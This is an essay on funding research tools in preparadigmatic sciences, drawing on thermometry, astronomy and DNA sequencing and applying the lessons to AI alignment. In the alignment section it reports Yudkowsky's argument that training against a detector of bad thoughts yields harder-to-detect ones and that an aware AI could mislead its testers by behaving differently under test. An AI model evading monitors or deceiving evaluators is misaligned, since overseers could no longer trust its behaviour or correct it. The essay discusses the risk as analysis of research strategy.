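# Funding Tools and Shared Infrastructure to Speed Up Immature Sciences

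## The case for funding tools when ideas are scarce

A research tool is an instrument, method, dataset or piece of software that researchers other than its makers can use, such as a telescope open to visiting astronomers or a public database of gene sequences. Shared infrastructure means research tools maintained for a whole field, with the staff, standards and funding needed to keep them running. A government or foundation that wants to speed up a science can pay for tools and infrastructure, or it can pay for more researchers, usually through grants to separate projects.

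Choosing what to fund is hardest in a young science that is short of good ideas. Some people argue that money does more good there when it buys tools, because better tools let existing researchers test their ideas faster and observe things they could not before. This argument is relevant to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are hard to supervise. Some alignment researchers describe their field as young and short of good ideas.

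### Fields without a paradigm

The usual account of an immature science comes from the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn. In *The Route to Normal Science*, the second chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he calls a past achievement a "paradigm" if a research community accepts it as the foundation for its further work. It must be impressive enough to draw people away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty to do, as Newton's *Opticks* was for the study of light. One function of a paradigm, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, is to give scientists puzzles to solve.

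A preparadigmatic field has no such achievement, and its researchers do not yet agree on the basic concepts, the problems that matter or what counts as a solution. In optics before Newton, one school took light to be particles leaving an object, another took it to be a change in the medium between the object and the eye, and a third thought the eye itself gave something off. Every writer had to build the subject again from its foundations and could choose fairly freely which observations to explain. Electricity was in the same state in the early eighteenth century when, according to Kuhn, there were almost as many views of it as important experimenters. Some started from attraction and friction and put off the study of conduction. Others thought of electricity as a fluid, started from conduction, and then had trouble explaining attraction and repulsion.

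Facts alone did not help these researchers much. Without a theory, all facts look about equally relevant, so researchers collect whatever is easiest to find. Kuhn calls the result "a morass". Seventeenth-century natural histories of heat listed the heating of mixtures, which later proved revealing, alongside the warmth of dung heaps, which remained uninformative for a long time. Almost none of the early histories of electricity mention that chaff attracted to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again.

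Kuhn's account has an implication for funders, though he was not writing about grants. In a mature field, extra money pays for more work on puzzles that everybody recognises, and the results build on one another. In a preparadigmatic field, it pays for work by people who start from different foundations, and the grant panel has no agreed standard for judging who is making progress. More grants may therefore achieve little. They can still be of some use, since Kuhn also holds that all the early schools of optics contributed concepts, phenomena and techniques that Newton drew on.

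### What a tool could change

The first argument for funding tools is that they can make experiments cheaper. A researcher whose experiments cost a tenth as much can run ten times as many on the same grant, including some that previously seemed too unlikely to succeed to justify the cost. The usual example is DNA sequencing, whose price fell enormously after the Human Genome Project.

Getting results sooner helps even when it saves no money, because researchers learn earlier whether an idea was right and can use that to choose the next one. Someone who waits a year for each result can correct course ten times in a decade, while someone who waits a month can do so 120 times. Hiring more researchers does not make up the difference, because each correction depends on the one before it. Ten researchers who each wait a year will have ten results at the end of it, but they will not yet have used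 any of them to guide their work.

A tool can also reveal phenomena that nobody was looking for. In the early 1740s, some researchers who believed electricity was a fluid tried to bottle it. At least two of them independently invented the Leyden jar, a glass vessel that stores electric charge. The jar behaved so oddly that Benjamin Franklin began trying to explain it almost as soon as he started studying electricity. Kuhn regards his success as the most effective argument for the theory that became the field's first paradigm.

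Last, a tool can outlast the project that paid for it. Other groups can use a dataset or a program for years at little extra cost. Economists call such a tool a public good, and markets supply too little of it because its makers find it hard to charge everyone who uses it. Universities have a similar problem, since a laboratory that spends two years writing software for everybody else loses two years of work on its own papers. Focused research organizations try to get around this. They are nonprofit teams that form for a limited time to build one missing tool, dataset or system.

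### A toy calculation

In a hypothetical field with a budget *B* of $10 million, each trial of an idea costs *c* and has the same independent chance *p* of succeeding. The budget pays for *B/c* trials, so the expected number of successes is *pB/c*. The chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*B/c*).

| Chance of success per trial | Cost per trial | Trials | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
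|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100,000 | 100 | 1 | 63% |
| 1% | $10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | over 99.9% |
| 0.001% | $100,000 | 100 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 0.001% | $10,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% |

At *p* = 1%, a tenfold fall in cost raises the field's expected successes from one to ten, whereas doubling the budget and hiring more people would raise them to two. Even if the tool takes $5 million of the budget, the other $5 million still pays for 500 trials and five expected successes. In general, a tool of price *T* that lowers the cost per trial from *c* to *c′* is worth buying when *T* is less than *B*(1 − *c′/c*), which is $9 million here. All of this assumes that researchers adopt the tool, since otherwise the cost per trial doesn't fall and the money is wasted.

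In the lower half of the table, expected successes also rise tenfold but stay close to zero, and the field still has a 99% chance of having none. The argument was meant for fields that are short of ideas, where *p* is presumably low, so the case for funding tools can't rest on cheap trials alone.

A tool that raises *p*, the chance that a trial succeeds, could justify the funding. Suppose an instrument leaves the cost per trial at $100,000 but shows researchers enough of what is going on to raise their chance of guessing right from 0.001% to 1%. Expected successes then rise a thousandfold, from 0.001 to 1. The Leyden jar seems to be an example, because it gave Franklin something definite to explain, which was more useful than cheaper glass rods would have been. A funder would still need to know whether anyone can build such an instrument on purpose.

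### Building the instrument before the theory

The obvious objection is that nobody can build the right instrument before knowing what to measure, and in a preparadigmatic field nobody knows what to measure. The Leyden jar is a poor counterexample, since its inventors already believed in an electrical fluid, and Kuhn thinks that someone exploring at random might never have found the jar. He also says that electricians designed much of their special equipment after Franklin's theory had united them. In *Kuhn's '5th Law of Thermodynamics'*, Bokulich and Bocchi trace a similar idea to Kuhn's 1961 paper on measurement, where he says that scientists judge an instrument reliable when its results compare well with existing theory. In *Kuhn and Measurement*, Fisher quotes another passage from that paper, in which Kuhn says that scientists often can't get good numbers until they "know what numbers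 they should be making nature yield".

The early history of the thermometer seems to support this. *Activation and Alignment* (2026), a study of the causes of the Scientific Revolution, points out that all the parts of a thermometer were available for more than fifteen hundred years before anyone made one. Hero of Alexandria had described the pneumatics in the first century, glassblowers could make narrow tubes, and astronomers used numerical scales. Galileo built a thermoscope, a device that shows warming and cooling without numbers, around 1593, but treated it as a curiosity. The physician Santorio Santorio added a scale and started measuring fevers only around 1610. Subsidising the relevant technology in the year 500 would have produced excellent glass tubes, but not a thermometer.

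The best reply also comes from thermometers. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science at Cambridge, gives it in his book *Inventing Temperature* (2004), but first he shows why the difficulty is even greater. To check that mercury expands evenly as it warms, you could plot its volume against the true temperature, but that requires a thermometer you already trust. You could instead use a theory of heat to predict the expansion, but testing the theory requires a thermometer too. In The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*, Chang recalls being completely stuck on this circle. NYU's lecture notes on *Inventing Temperature* state the problem generally. We want to know a quantity *X* but can observe only *Y*, so we need a law *X* = *f*(*Y*). We cannot test *f* without already having values of *X*.

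Chang calls his solution epistemic iteration. Researchers start from a standard they know is imperfect, use it to learn something, and then correct the standard. The first standard for temperature was the feeling of hot and cold. People trusted thermoscopes because the liquid mostly rose when they felt warmer. But if you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in a bucket of lukewarm water, it feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, while the thermoscope gives a single reading. So people came to trust the thermoscope over the sensations that had first led them to trust it.

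Adding numbers took much longer, because a scale needs fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman kept his own standards. According to NYU's notes, people tried a candle flame and snow, melting butter, deep cellars, and the hottest water that a still hand could bear. They settled on boiling water, though its temperature is not very steady. The Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to get the dissolved air out, then found that the water did not boil until about 112°C. Henry Cavendish's remedy was to put the thermometer in the steam instead.

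Even with fixed points, thermometers with different liquids disagreed in between. Where mercury read 50°, alcohol read 44° and water 26°. De Luc tried to find which was right by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions, but his calculation assumed that water takes the same amount of heat to warm by each degree, which John Dalton's theory of heat contradicted. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a test that needed much less theory. He reasoned that thermometers of a good type should at least agree with one another. Mercury thermometers failed this test, since two made with different kinds of glass read 360.5° and 354° when an air thermometer read 350°. Air thermometers filled to different densities agreed to within 0.3° up to about 340°. Regnault still relied on mercury thermometers for a small correction to his air thermometer.

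This answers the objection as stated, because scientists can build instruments before they have a finished theory and develop theories before they have a perfect instrument. But they need a starting point that is roughly right, and the answer may fail if they don't have one. NYU's notes compare epistemic iteration to Newton's method for solving *f*(*x*) = 0. You guess a solution *x*₀, improve it with the rule *xₙ₊₁* = *xₙ* − *f*(*xₙ*)/*f′*(*xₙ*), and repeat until the steps become tiny. This usually works very well if the first guess is decent, but the sequence may never converge if the guess is bad.

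Thermometry's success depended partly on luck. Boiling water worked as a fixed point because ordinary water is full of dissolved air, and steam worked because ordinary air is full of dust, but for a long time nobody knew that either mattered. Regnault was also lucky. He tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other, and his test couldn't have settled which type to use if two types had both passed but given different readings. Chang accepts that iteration can reach a dead end, and gives alchemy as an example.

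Some concepts may also be impossible to standardize this way. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* argues that researchers can standardize the meaning of temperature but not the meaning of quality of life. Chang and Barwich (2015) are more hopeful in *Sensory Measurements*, which extends the iterative account to tests of smell. But a smell test still uses a vial of a known substance. It is unclear whether "aligned" is more like temperature or quality of life in this respect.

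It also took more than two hundred years to get from Santorio's scale to Regnault's results. The instruments used in that time were mostly small and replaceable, so a maker who chose the wrong fixed point lost only a few glass tubes. A funder who puts a fortune into one design at the start cannot count on recovering so easily from a mistake.

### What alignment research is short of

In a set of project proposals on the Effective Altruism Forum, alignment researcher Leo Gao describes alignment research as "largely preparadigmatic" but with lots of funding. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that AI measurement, including attempts to infer traits such as dishonesty or scheming, still lacks the formal methods that physics and psychology use in their measurements. The argument for tools should apply to exactly this kind of field, with money, few agreed concepts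 and poor instruments, but its members disagree about what the money could buy.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks money can buy very little progress in AI alignment. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he writes that the field attracts people to problems on which they can appear to succeed, and has no way of recognising real progress. He thinks a billion dollars would "produce mostly noise". Hiring proven geniuses at $5 million each would not help either, he argues, because they made their names in fields where good and bad results are easy to tell apart, and in alignment neither they nor their funders could tell the difference. He has slightly more hope for large retrospective prizes for good work.

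The toy model leaves out this problem because it assumes that everyone can recognize a success. Suppose instead that 5% of failed trials look like successes. At *p* = 1%, a hundred trials give one real success and about five false ones. If trials become ten times cheaper, the field gets ten real successes and about fifty false ones, so the proportion doesn't improve. At *p* = 0.001%, a thousand trials give about fifty false successes and almost certainly no real one. Yudkowsky describes roughly this situation. If he is right, a tool that only makes research cheaper will add noise. To help, a tool would have to come with ground truth, an answer known independently of the tool, so that researchers can check its readings and discard the false successes.

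Yudkowsky doubts that tools can do this where it matters most. He argues that training an AI system against a detector of bad thoughts partly trains it to have bad thoughts that are harder to detect, and that a sufficiently aware system could choose its visible behaviour to mislead its testers. This is the most serious difference from thermometry, since Regnault's mercury could not change its behaviour to mislead him. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says he does not think the problem is impossible for human science with a hundred years and unlimited attempts, both of which thermometry had, but he expects alignment to have neither.

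His claim that the field cannot recognise progress is harder to assess, because he makes it in general terms without working through cases. He also says that funders cannot judge the work without his close supervision, so it is unclear how anyone else would check the claim. His point about detectors is more convincing because he gives a mechanism.

In *How to turn money into AI safety?*, Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, also asks why money goes unspent but reaches a different diagnosis. He argues that the field lacks places to train people, research groups to employ them, and funders with the capacity to vet proposals, and he doesn't treat talent as a bottleneck. A new group needs founders with a reputation, which they must first earn in an existing group, and this limits how fast the number of groups can grow. Better vetting would help, and he imagines a grantmaker who can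 spend four days on a single proposal and then give the applicant suggestions.

Steiner's essay gives reasons both for and against funding tools. He is fairly confident that researchers give much more value per dollar than a bigger facilities budget, which weighs against tools, though he allows that this could change if demand for computing power grows sharply. But he also advises founders without a reputation to promise something easy to understand and verify. His example is a hotel for people working on altruistic causes, but a dataset would also fit, because a funder can check that it exists and count its users without settling any deep question about alignment.

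The replies to Steiner's essay show the disagreement. One commenter objects that the field is preparadigmatic, so nobody knows what to put in a textbook or how to divide the problem among new staff. Another warning is that large sums, spent without a clear idea of the goal, reward people for looking good to funders. Someone else thinks scarce funding encourages this more, since every rejection teaches applicants to imitate what funders seem to like. A researcher who would like to write courses and mentor newcomers says they have never seen such work outweigh research in a funding or hiring decision. A member of an academic safety laboratory says it has no large computing cluster or research engineers, and that projects more than a year old are still waiting for someone to carry them out. This is only one laboratory's account, but shared infrastructure could relieve the shortage it describes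 without requiring new ideas.

That backlog also gives some support to the more optimistic view that alignment now has testable research programmes, whatever its researchers think about fundamentals. Steiner himself mentions questions about GPT-2 and GPT-3 that he could have tested if he had had the time. Researchers can now give a model a known flaw and see whether another researcher's method finds it. People who disagree about nearly everything else can interpret the result of such a trial. On this view, the 2022 picture of a field that cannot recognise progress is out of date, and tools that make these trials cheaper and faster are worth funding.

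The optimists are right that a field can run informative experiments without a paradigm, as the electricians before Franklin did. But each school of electricians could pick experiments that suited its own theory, so testability guarantees little. A method that reliably finds deliberately planted flaws may still miss those that arise on their own, in which case the field will have made measurable progress on the wrong problem.

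The value of such tools therefore depends largely on how small, testable steps relate to the large conceptual ones, and Gao sets out several possibilities. Incremental work might have no effect on when a paradigm shift comes, or might serve only to keep cautious funders paying. In either case, tools that speed it up would do little for the deeper problem. But tools could matter a great deal if most shifts begin as attempts at a small improvement that happen to uncover something deeper, or if shifts are impossible until enough small improvements have accumulated. Gao does not choose among these possibilities, but proposes that somebody study the history of AI and other sciences to find out.

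## Telescopes and open sky surveys

Astronomy already has the kind of historical study that Gao proposes. In *Cosmic Discovery* (1981, reissued in 2019), the Cornell astronomer Martin Harwit examined what had made it possible to discover every major kind of object and phenomenon in the sky. It was usually a new instrument, and theorists had seldom predicted what it would find.

### Harwit's list of discoveries

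Astronomers have no agreed definition of a phenomenon, so Harwit chose those that feature prominently in textbooks, reference works and conferences. *Physicists and astronomy*, his article summarising the book, lists 43. Stars, planets and novae were known in antiquity, but thirteen of the 43 date from 1962 to 1974, including quasars, pulsars and gamma-ray bursts. Harwit dated each phenomenon by its first unambiguous published report. Someone had often recorded the object earlier without noticing anything odd, and the explanation could come much later.

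Harwit then checked how old the necessary technology was when each discovery happened. The great majority of discoveries between 1954 and 1979 came within five years of astronomers first using a technique they depended on, and none came from an instrument more than 25 years old. He infers that a new instrument soon stops producing surprises and becomes a routine tool for studying known phenomena. Further surprises need much better equipment. Radio telescopes that could resolve about a second of arc (1/3600 of a degree) helped to find quasars, but finding superluminal sources, which appear to expand faster than light, took a thousandfold improvement in resolution. *The exploration of the unknown* (2009) suggests that a new facility has the best chance of finding something new if it is at least ten times better in some respect, such as sensitivity or resolution.

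Theory played a smaller part. In a 1983 talk at the US National Radio Astronomy Observatory, Harwit said that astronomers had made few predictions compared with the number of explanations they found afterwards. Even a correct prediction could go unused. George Gamow, Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman predicted that the Big Bang had left behind faint microwave radiation, more than a decade before Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson found it in 1965. But Penzias and Wilson were trying to explain noise in an antenna at Bell Labs, and the Princeton physicists who identified its source did not know about the earlier prediction.

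Later counts looked at how many discoveries astronomers had planned, which is slightly different from how many they had predicted. *The SKA Mid-frequency All-sky Continuum Survey* (2014), part of the scientific case for a new radio telescope, cites a tally by the astronomer Ron Ekers in which seven of 18 major discoveries over 60 years were planned. *Discovering the Unexpected in Astronomical Survey Data* (2016) examines *National Geographic*'s list of the Hubble Space Telescope's ten best discoveries. One was a key project in the proposal for funding Hubble, individual scientists had planned another four, and nobody had planned the other five, which include dark energy, the only Hubble discovery to win a Nobel Prize.

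Funders can't use these counts to estimate how often a new instrument leads to a discovery, because the counts leave out instruments that found nothing new. Part of Harwit's pattern is also unavoidable since, as he points out, nobody can find an X-ray star without an X-ray detector. He was surprised by how quickly discoveries followed new techniques. But radio, infrared, X-ray and gamma-ray astronomy all began or grew rapidly around the period he relies on most, so almost any discovery at that time was likely to use a recent technique.

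Harwit also tried to estimate how many phenomena were left to find. One of his methods, as *The Exploration of the Unknown* describes it, resembles the way ecologists estimate a fish population from the number of tagged fish in a second catch. If new kinds of instrument mostly rediscover phenomena that other kinds already found, few can remain. By this sort of reasoning, he thought astronomers had seen perhaps 30% to 40% of the major phenomena they would ever detect. NASA's *Historical Perspective* later added about twenty phenomena to his 43, so he was at least right that plenty remained.

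### A rocket aimed at the Moon

The start of X-ray astronomy shows how such a discovery can happen. The atmosphere absorbs X-rays from space, so astronomers have to put their detectors above it. Around 1960, they knew the Sun emits X-rays but didn't know whether anything else in the sky was bright enough in X-rays to detect.

Riccardo Giacconi's group at American Science and Engineering, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, decided to look for X-rays from objects other than the Sun. Giacconi explained in his Nobel lecture that they considered supernova remnants and several unusual kinds of star, but their estimates of how bright these would be were very uncertain. The Moon seemed more promising, because X-rays from the Sun should make its surface fluoresce. The Air Force paid for most of the work, according to the astrophysicist Wallace Tucker.

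The group's new detector was 50 to 100 times more sensitive than any flown before. It had a larger area, so it caught more X-rays. Its wide field of view made it more likely that a source would pass in front of it during the rocket's few minutes above the atmosphere. It also had an anticoincidence shield, which is a second detector around the first. A cosmic-ray particle usually passes through both detectors and triggers them at once, whereas an X-ray triggers only the inner one. The group could therefore discard simultaneous signals and remove most of the false counts that would have hidden a faint source.

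The first two attempts to detect X-rays from the Moon failed, according to the Chandra X-ray Observatory's *X-ray Astronomy*. One rocket misfired, and on the other the door in front of the detector did not open. The third rocket flew on June 18, 1962, and found a strong source of X-rays in the direction of the constellation Scorpius, not the Moon.

The wide field of view was now a drawback. According to *Observational Results of X-ray Astronomy*, the signal was so broad that nobody could tell the source's size or exact position. The group repeated the experiment in October 1962, when that part of the sky was below the horizon, and the strong signal was absent. It reappeared on a flight in June 1963. Meanwhile, Herbert Friedman and three colleagues had launched a counter about ten times as sensitive. In 1966, another flight by Giacconi's group located the source about a thousand times more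 accurately, and Time's *X Rays from Scorpio* reported that it was an insignificant-looking blue star that astronomers had already photographed.

Astronomers had had no reason to pick out Scorpius X-1, because every square degree of sky contains about a hundred stars that look brighter, according to NASA's *Early Observation of Sco X-1*. But by Giacconi's account, its X-rays alone carry about a thousand times as much energy as the Sun gives off at all wavelengths. Astronomers now explain it as a neutron star pulling gas off a companion star. By 1966 they had also found X-ray galaxies, and Giacconi later shared the Nobel Prize in Physics for his part in starting X-ray astronomy.

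A grant panel that asked only whether X-rays from the Moon were interesting might reasonably have rejected this project. *Serendipity in Astronomy* (2009) criticizes panels for using "fishing expedition" as an insult and making too little allowance for luck. But Giacconi's group was not searching blindly, because it knew that X-rays from the sky were almost unexplored and that a hundredfold gain in sensitivity would be worth having whatever the rocket found.

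A detector can also record something new without anyone noticing. X-ray data on the Crab Nebula, taken just before radio astronomers discovered pulsars, later turned out to contain pulses. Until then, nobody had analysed the data in a way that would reveal them.

### From private instruments to public archives

Cases like the Crab pulses are a good reason to keep old data where other people can reanalyse them. But Harwit's history also gives reason for caution about sharing instruments. Giacconi's group and many other discoverers on Harwit's list had sole use of their instruments. They had often built them themselves, so they could modify them and tell a fault from a real signal. Engineers at Bell Labs had measured about two degrees of unexplained noise in 1961, but Penzias and Wilson knew their antenna well enough to insist that the noise needed an explanation.

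Harwit therefore doubted that national observatories, where visitors use equipment they barely know, would be good at discovery. Whitham Reeve, an amateur radio astronomer who reviewed the book, says none of the 43 discoveries came from a national centre. That would be a poor record for shared infrastructure, though the American national observatories were only about 25 years old when Harwit wrote. Hubble, a shared telescope, has since produced several unplanned discoveries, so his doubt looks too strong.

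The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI) in Baltimore runs Hubble's science operations. Astronomers submit proposals for observing time, and demand has been about two to twelve times what the telescope can accept, according to STScI's *By the Numbers*. STScI staff calibrate the data, remove the effects of the instrument and document their work so that others can use the results. The team that proposed the observation usually has exclusive access for a limited period, after which anyone can download the data. STScI also awards grants for research with Hubble, which reached $38 million in 2023, and some of this money pays for work on old data.

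*The Impact of the MAST Data Archive* (Shaw, Novacescu and colleagues, 2025) classifies a paper as archival if none of its authors belonged to the team that made the observations. By 1998, eight years after Hubble's launch, archival papers had begun to outnumber those by the original teams. The summary gives a current ratio of more than three to one. The detailed discussion, which includes partly archival papers, gives only a ratio of more than two to one. By either figure, most of the papers come from people who did not plan the observations. Hubble data have led to more than 22,000 papers since 1991, including a record 1,072 in 2024.

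Researchers often fear that releasing data early will let competitors publish first. When Hubble's managers cut the maximum period of exclusive access from twelve months to six, Shaw and colleagues found no clear change in how quickly a first paper appeared. A typical first paper takes about a year and a half, well past the six-month limit, yet the original teams still usually publish first.

These figures warrant caution, partly because most of the people who compiled them work at the institute that runs the archive. The figures also don't measure how much difference the archive made, because the outsiders would presumably have written other papers without it. Some growth was likely anyway, since the number of papers in astronomy's main journals grew more than fivefold over five decades. Shaw and colleagues call an archive a modest investment, which seems fair next to a telescope that has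 cost billions of dollars, but producing the data also required paying for the telescope.

The Sloan Digital Sky Survey, which began in 2000, took sharing further by turning its images into a catalogue that anyone could search online. Its telescope in New Mexico scanned a large part of the sky instead of pointing wherever visitors asked. The survey released its data in stages, after its own members had early access. The magazine *Astronomy* (2005) suggested that the volume of data from such surveys might become a tool of discovery, which makes sense because a very rare object may show up only in a very large sample.

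Comparing insiders with outsiders is harder for a survey than for Hubble. The survey team observes for everyone, so in a sense almost every paper is archival. Many users also work only from the finished catalogue, and a count of papers can easily miss them. The Hubble archive's count, for instance, leaves out most papers that use catalogues other people made from its data.

### The Vera C. Rubin Observatory

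The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile combines the sensitivity of a large telescope with Sloan's approach. Its ten-year survey of the southern sky began at the end of June 2026, as the Department of Energy announced in *Action! NSF–DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory Begins Capturing the Greatest Cosmic Movie*. *Astronomy's upper bounds*, in Physics Today, gave 2023 as the date for first light, but the public did not see the telescope's first images until June 2025.

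The Rubin Observatory takes an image about every 40 seconds and will return to each point in the sky roughly 800 times, according to Laser Focus World's *NSF-DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory begins capturing a ‘movie’ of the cosmos*. It sends astronomers as many as seven million alerts a night about changes in the sky. Early test observations revealed more than 11,000 new asteroids in a month and a half. The final dataset will be open to scientists and the public.

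Nobody can look at seven million alerts a night, so software has to select the ones that deserve attention, and programmers will tend to write it around the objects they already know. The proposal for the SKA radio survey makes this point about its own data and recommends software designed to look for the unexpected. Robert Hanbury Brown, a pioneer of radio astronomy, had a broader worry about very large instruments. At the 1983 meeting where Harwit spoke, he said that you can end up "working for the instrument, rather than the instrument working for you". This is one way lock-in starts, when a widely used tool keeps a field on the questions it makes easy.

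### Why astronomers know where to look

Harwit's work suggests how astronomy funders can deliberately choose instruments that are more likely to find something unexpected. He charted wavelength against the finest detail that telescopes could resolve, and shaded the areas that existing instruments covered. Most of the phenomena discovered in the 1960s and 1970s lay outside the area that astronomers could reach in 1959. NASA officials told him that they used such charts to see whether a proposed instrument would cover a blank area, and looked more carefully at those that would.

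However, the chart depends on a great deal of established physics. Physicists already knew that X-rays and radio waves belong to one spectrum. They could also work out where the chart should end, since interstellar gas absorbs the longest radio waves and collisions destroy the most energetic gamma rays. Harwit calls astronomy immature, partly because its discoveries were so surprising and its theories so rarely predicted them. But although astronomers didn't know what was in the sky, they did know how light and lenses work, which gave them a much better starting point than the first makers of thermometers had.

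Alignment researchers have no agreed equivalent of wavelength. They can tell that an instrument reads more of a model's internal activity than the last one did, but not yet which kinds of reading would reveal an unsafe goal, or how much of the space of possible readings they have covered. The sky also doesn't change with what astronomers believe. Scorpius X-1 was there for every group that looked, whereas Yudkowsky warns that an AI system might behave differently under test.

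At the 1983 meeting, Geoffrey Burbidge of Kitt Peak National Observatory agreed with a colleague that the chance of finding something new by opening up another part of the spectrum was probably falling, since few parts remained. He added that an early discovery can discourage later ones. For example, he said everyone was so sure the microwave background came from the Big Bang that an astronomer who saw it vary would struggle to publish the result.

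LIGO, the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory, shows what a funder can do when a theory is mature. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and by the time the US National Science Foundation agreed to build LIGO, astronomers had seen two neutron stars spiral towards each other at the rate his theory predicted. Physicists could calculate what the waves from colliding black holes should look like and roughly how sensitive a detector would have to be. The first version of LIGO ran from 2002 to 2010 and detected nothing. Its funders had already agreed to pay for an upgrade, and in 2015 the improved detectors recorded the collision of two black holes.

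Without such a theory, a failure is much harder to interpret. An instrument that finds nothing may need more sensitivity, or it may be measuring the wrong thing, and a funder who has spent heavily on it will be tempted to believe the first explanation. Giacconi's group had no theory to predict what it would find beyond the Moon, but like the early makers of thermometers, it could afford to try again. It launched five rockets in about three years, including the two that failed.

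## The Human Genome Project and the fall in sequencing costs

The benefit of better tools is easier to assess for DNA sequencing than for a telescope, because it can be measured as a fall in price. But accounts of sequencing often merge two programmes. The Human Genome Project ran from 1990 to 2003 and produced one reference sequence of human DNA for about $2.7 billion. The Advanced Sequencing Technology programme, better known as the $1,000 Genome programme, ran from 2004 to 2014 and gave out about $220 million to develop cheaper sequencing methods. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), helped to lead the first and ran the second.

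The price of sequencing began its steepest fall more than four years after the Human Genome Project ended. The method most responsible came from a company founded in Cambridge, England, six years before the $1,000 Genome programme began. It is therefore unclear how much credit either programme deserves for the fall.

### One genome for $2.7 billion

The first estimates of the cost of sequencing the human genome were far too low. *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, by Wetterstrand and LoTempio, reports that around 1985 people expected to spend about $100 million over ten to twenty years. By 1988, a National Academy of Sciences plan called for $200 million a year for fifteen years. The project finished in thirteen years and slightly under that budget, in 1991 dollars.

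The $2.7 billion also paid for new technology, chromosome maps and the sequencing of simpler organisms' genomes. Sequencing human DNA cost only about a sixth of that, roughly $300 million for a working draft in 2000 and another $150 million to finish it by 2003.

DNA is a chain of four chemical units called bases (A, C, G and T), and the human genome has about three billion of them. The project read them with a method that Fred Sanger and Alan Coulson developed in the 1970s. *DNA sequencing at 40* (Shendure, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2017) explains how it works. An enzyme copies a fragment of DNA in four tubes, always starting from the same point. Each tube also contains a little of a defective version of one base, which stops the copy wherever the enzyme happens to use it. Copies in the A tube therefore end at various As. A gel then sorts all the copies by length, finely enough to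 separate two that differ by a single base. If the shortest copy comes from the G tube and the next shortest from the A tube, the new strand begins GA.

A few years earlier, Walter Gilbert and Allan Maxam had taken two years to read 24 bases. Sanger's method could read hundreds in an afternoon, and by 1987 automated machines could read about 1,000 a day. At that rate, one machine would still have taken more than 8,000 years to read three billion bases once.

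Many small improvements made the project feasible. Four coloured dyes allowed one reaction to replace four, thin capillaries replaced hand-poured gels, and a program called phred scored the reliability of each base so that people no longer had to check every reading. By 2001 the largest centres were producing up to ten million bases a day. Some of the scientists had visited a Motorola phone factory to learn how an assembly line works. One of them, Richard Myers, recalled that it was hard to improve a production line while it was running, so a centre needed a separate development team that was close enough to the line to know which steps were slow. Some founders of focused research organizations use this kind of engineering effort as their model.

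The project's planners also put off most of the human sequencing until it was cheaper. They started with smaller genomes, including those of yeast (about 12 million bases) and a roundworm (about 100 million). A mistake in the method would have cost far less on yeast than on the human genome, which is about 250 times as large.

In 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and a new company, Celera, set out to sequence the human genome before the public project did. The public project divided the genome into large pieces of known position, then broke up and sequenced each piece. Celera broke up the whole genome at once and used software to reassemble it, which was faster but harder to get right because the genome contains many near-identical repeats. The public project moved up the deadline for its own draft, and both groups published in February 2001.

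Celera also had an advantage in that it could combine the public project's data with its own sequence, which it sold by subscription. At a meeting in Bermuda in 1996, the public project's leaders had agreed to post any assembled stretch longer than about a thousand bases online within a day, for anyone to use. The economist Heidi Williams later used the difference in access between the two sets of data to study whether Celera's restrictions slowed research.

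The Bermuda rules were much stricter than Hubble's, which let observers keep their data for up to six months. A genome centre had less to lose by sharing, since its funders judged it mainly on the quantity, quality and cost of its sequence. The rules also prevented centres from using a publicly funded sequence to get a head start in the search for disease genes. They might be harder to impose on a laboratory whose next grant depends on publishing the first interpretation of its data.

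### Millions of fragments at once

By 2004, according to Shendure and colleagues, a Sanger machine could read 600 to 700 bases for about $1, and further improvements were becoming marginal. For a usable genome, the machines had to read each position about six times on average (sixfold coverage) to fill gaps and catch errors. That comes to 18 billion bases, or about 28 million readings at $1 each, which is close to NHGRI's January 2004 estimate of $28.8 million per genome.

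Each fragment needed its own reaction and its own capillary run, so a centre had to run roughly twice as many reactions to double its output. *Rise of the Machines* (Gresham and Kruglyak, 2008) gives this as the reason genome projects needed warehouse-sized buildings.

Massively parallel sequencing removed the separate reactions. In the version that became dominant, a technician breaks up the DNA and attaches the fragments to a glass surface. The machine copies each fragment in place to form a small cluster bright enough for a camera to detect. It then washes all four bases over the surface, each with its own coloured dye and a chemical block that lets only one base at a time join each growing strand. A camera records the colour of every cluster, and the machine removes the dyes and blocks before the next cycle of bases. After 35 cycles, it has read 35 bases from every cluster.

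A single wash of chemicals reaches every fragment on the surface, whether there are a thousand or a billion. Engineers could therefore cut the cost per base by packing the clusters more tightly and taking better pictures, without using much more of the expensive chemicals.

The first readings were very short. A 35-base fragment may match many places in a genome, and assembling a complex genome from such fragments alone is very hard. But a computer can usually find where they belong by comparing them with a similar genome that has already been sequenced. The Human Genome Project had just provided one. This reference was probably the project's largest contribution to the fall in costs, and that contribution depended on the public being able to use the sequence.

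### The price of a genome since 2001

Since 2001, NHGRI has estimated what it costs its centres to sequence a human-sized genome. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand's *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions* shows these estimates beside a line for Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

| Date | Cost per genome | Cost if it had followed Moore's law |
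|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95,263,072 | $95,263,072 |
| October 2004 | $18,519,312 | $33,680,582 |
| October 2007 | $7,147,571 | $11,907,884 |
| October 2008 | $342,502 | $8,420,146 |
| January 2010 | $46,774 | $5,459,789 |
| January 2012 | $7,666 | $2,729,894 |
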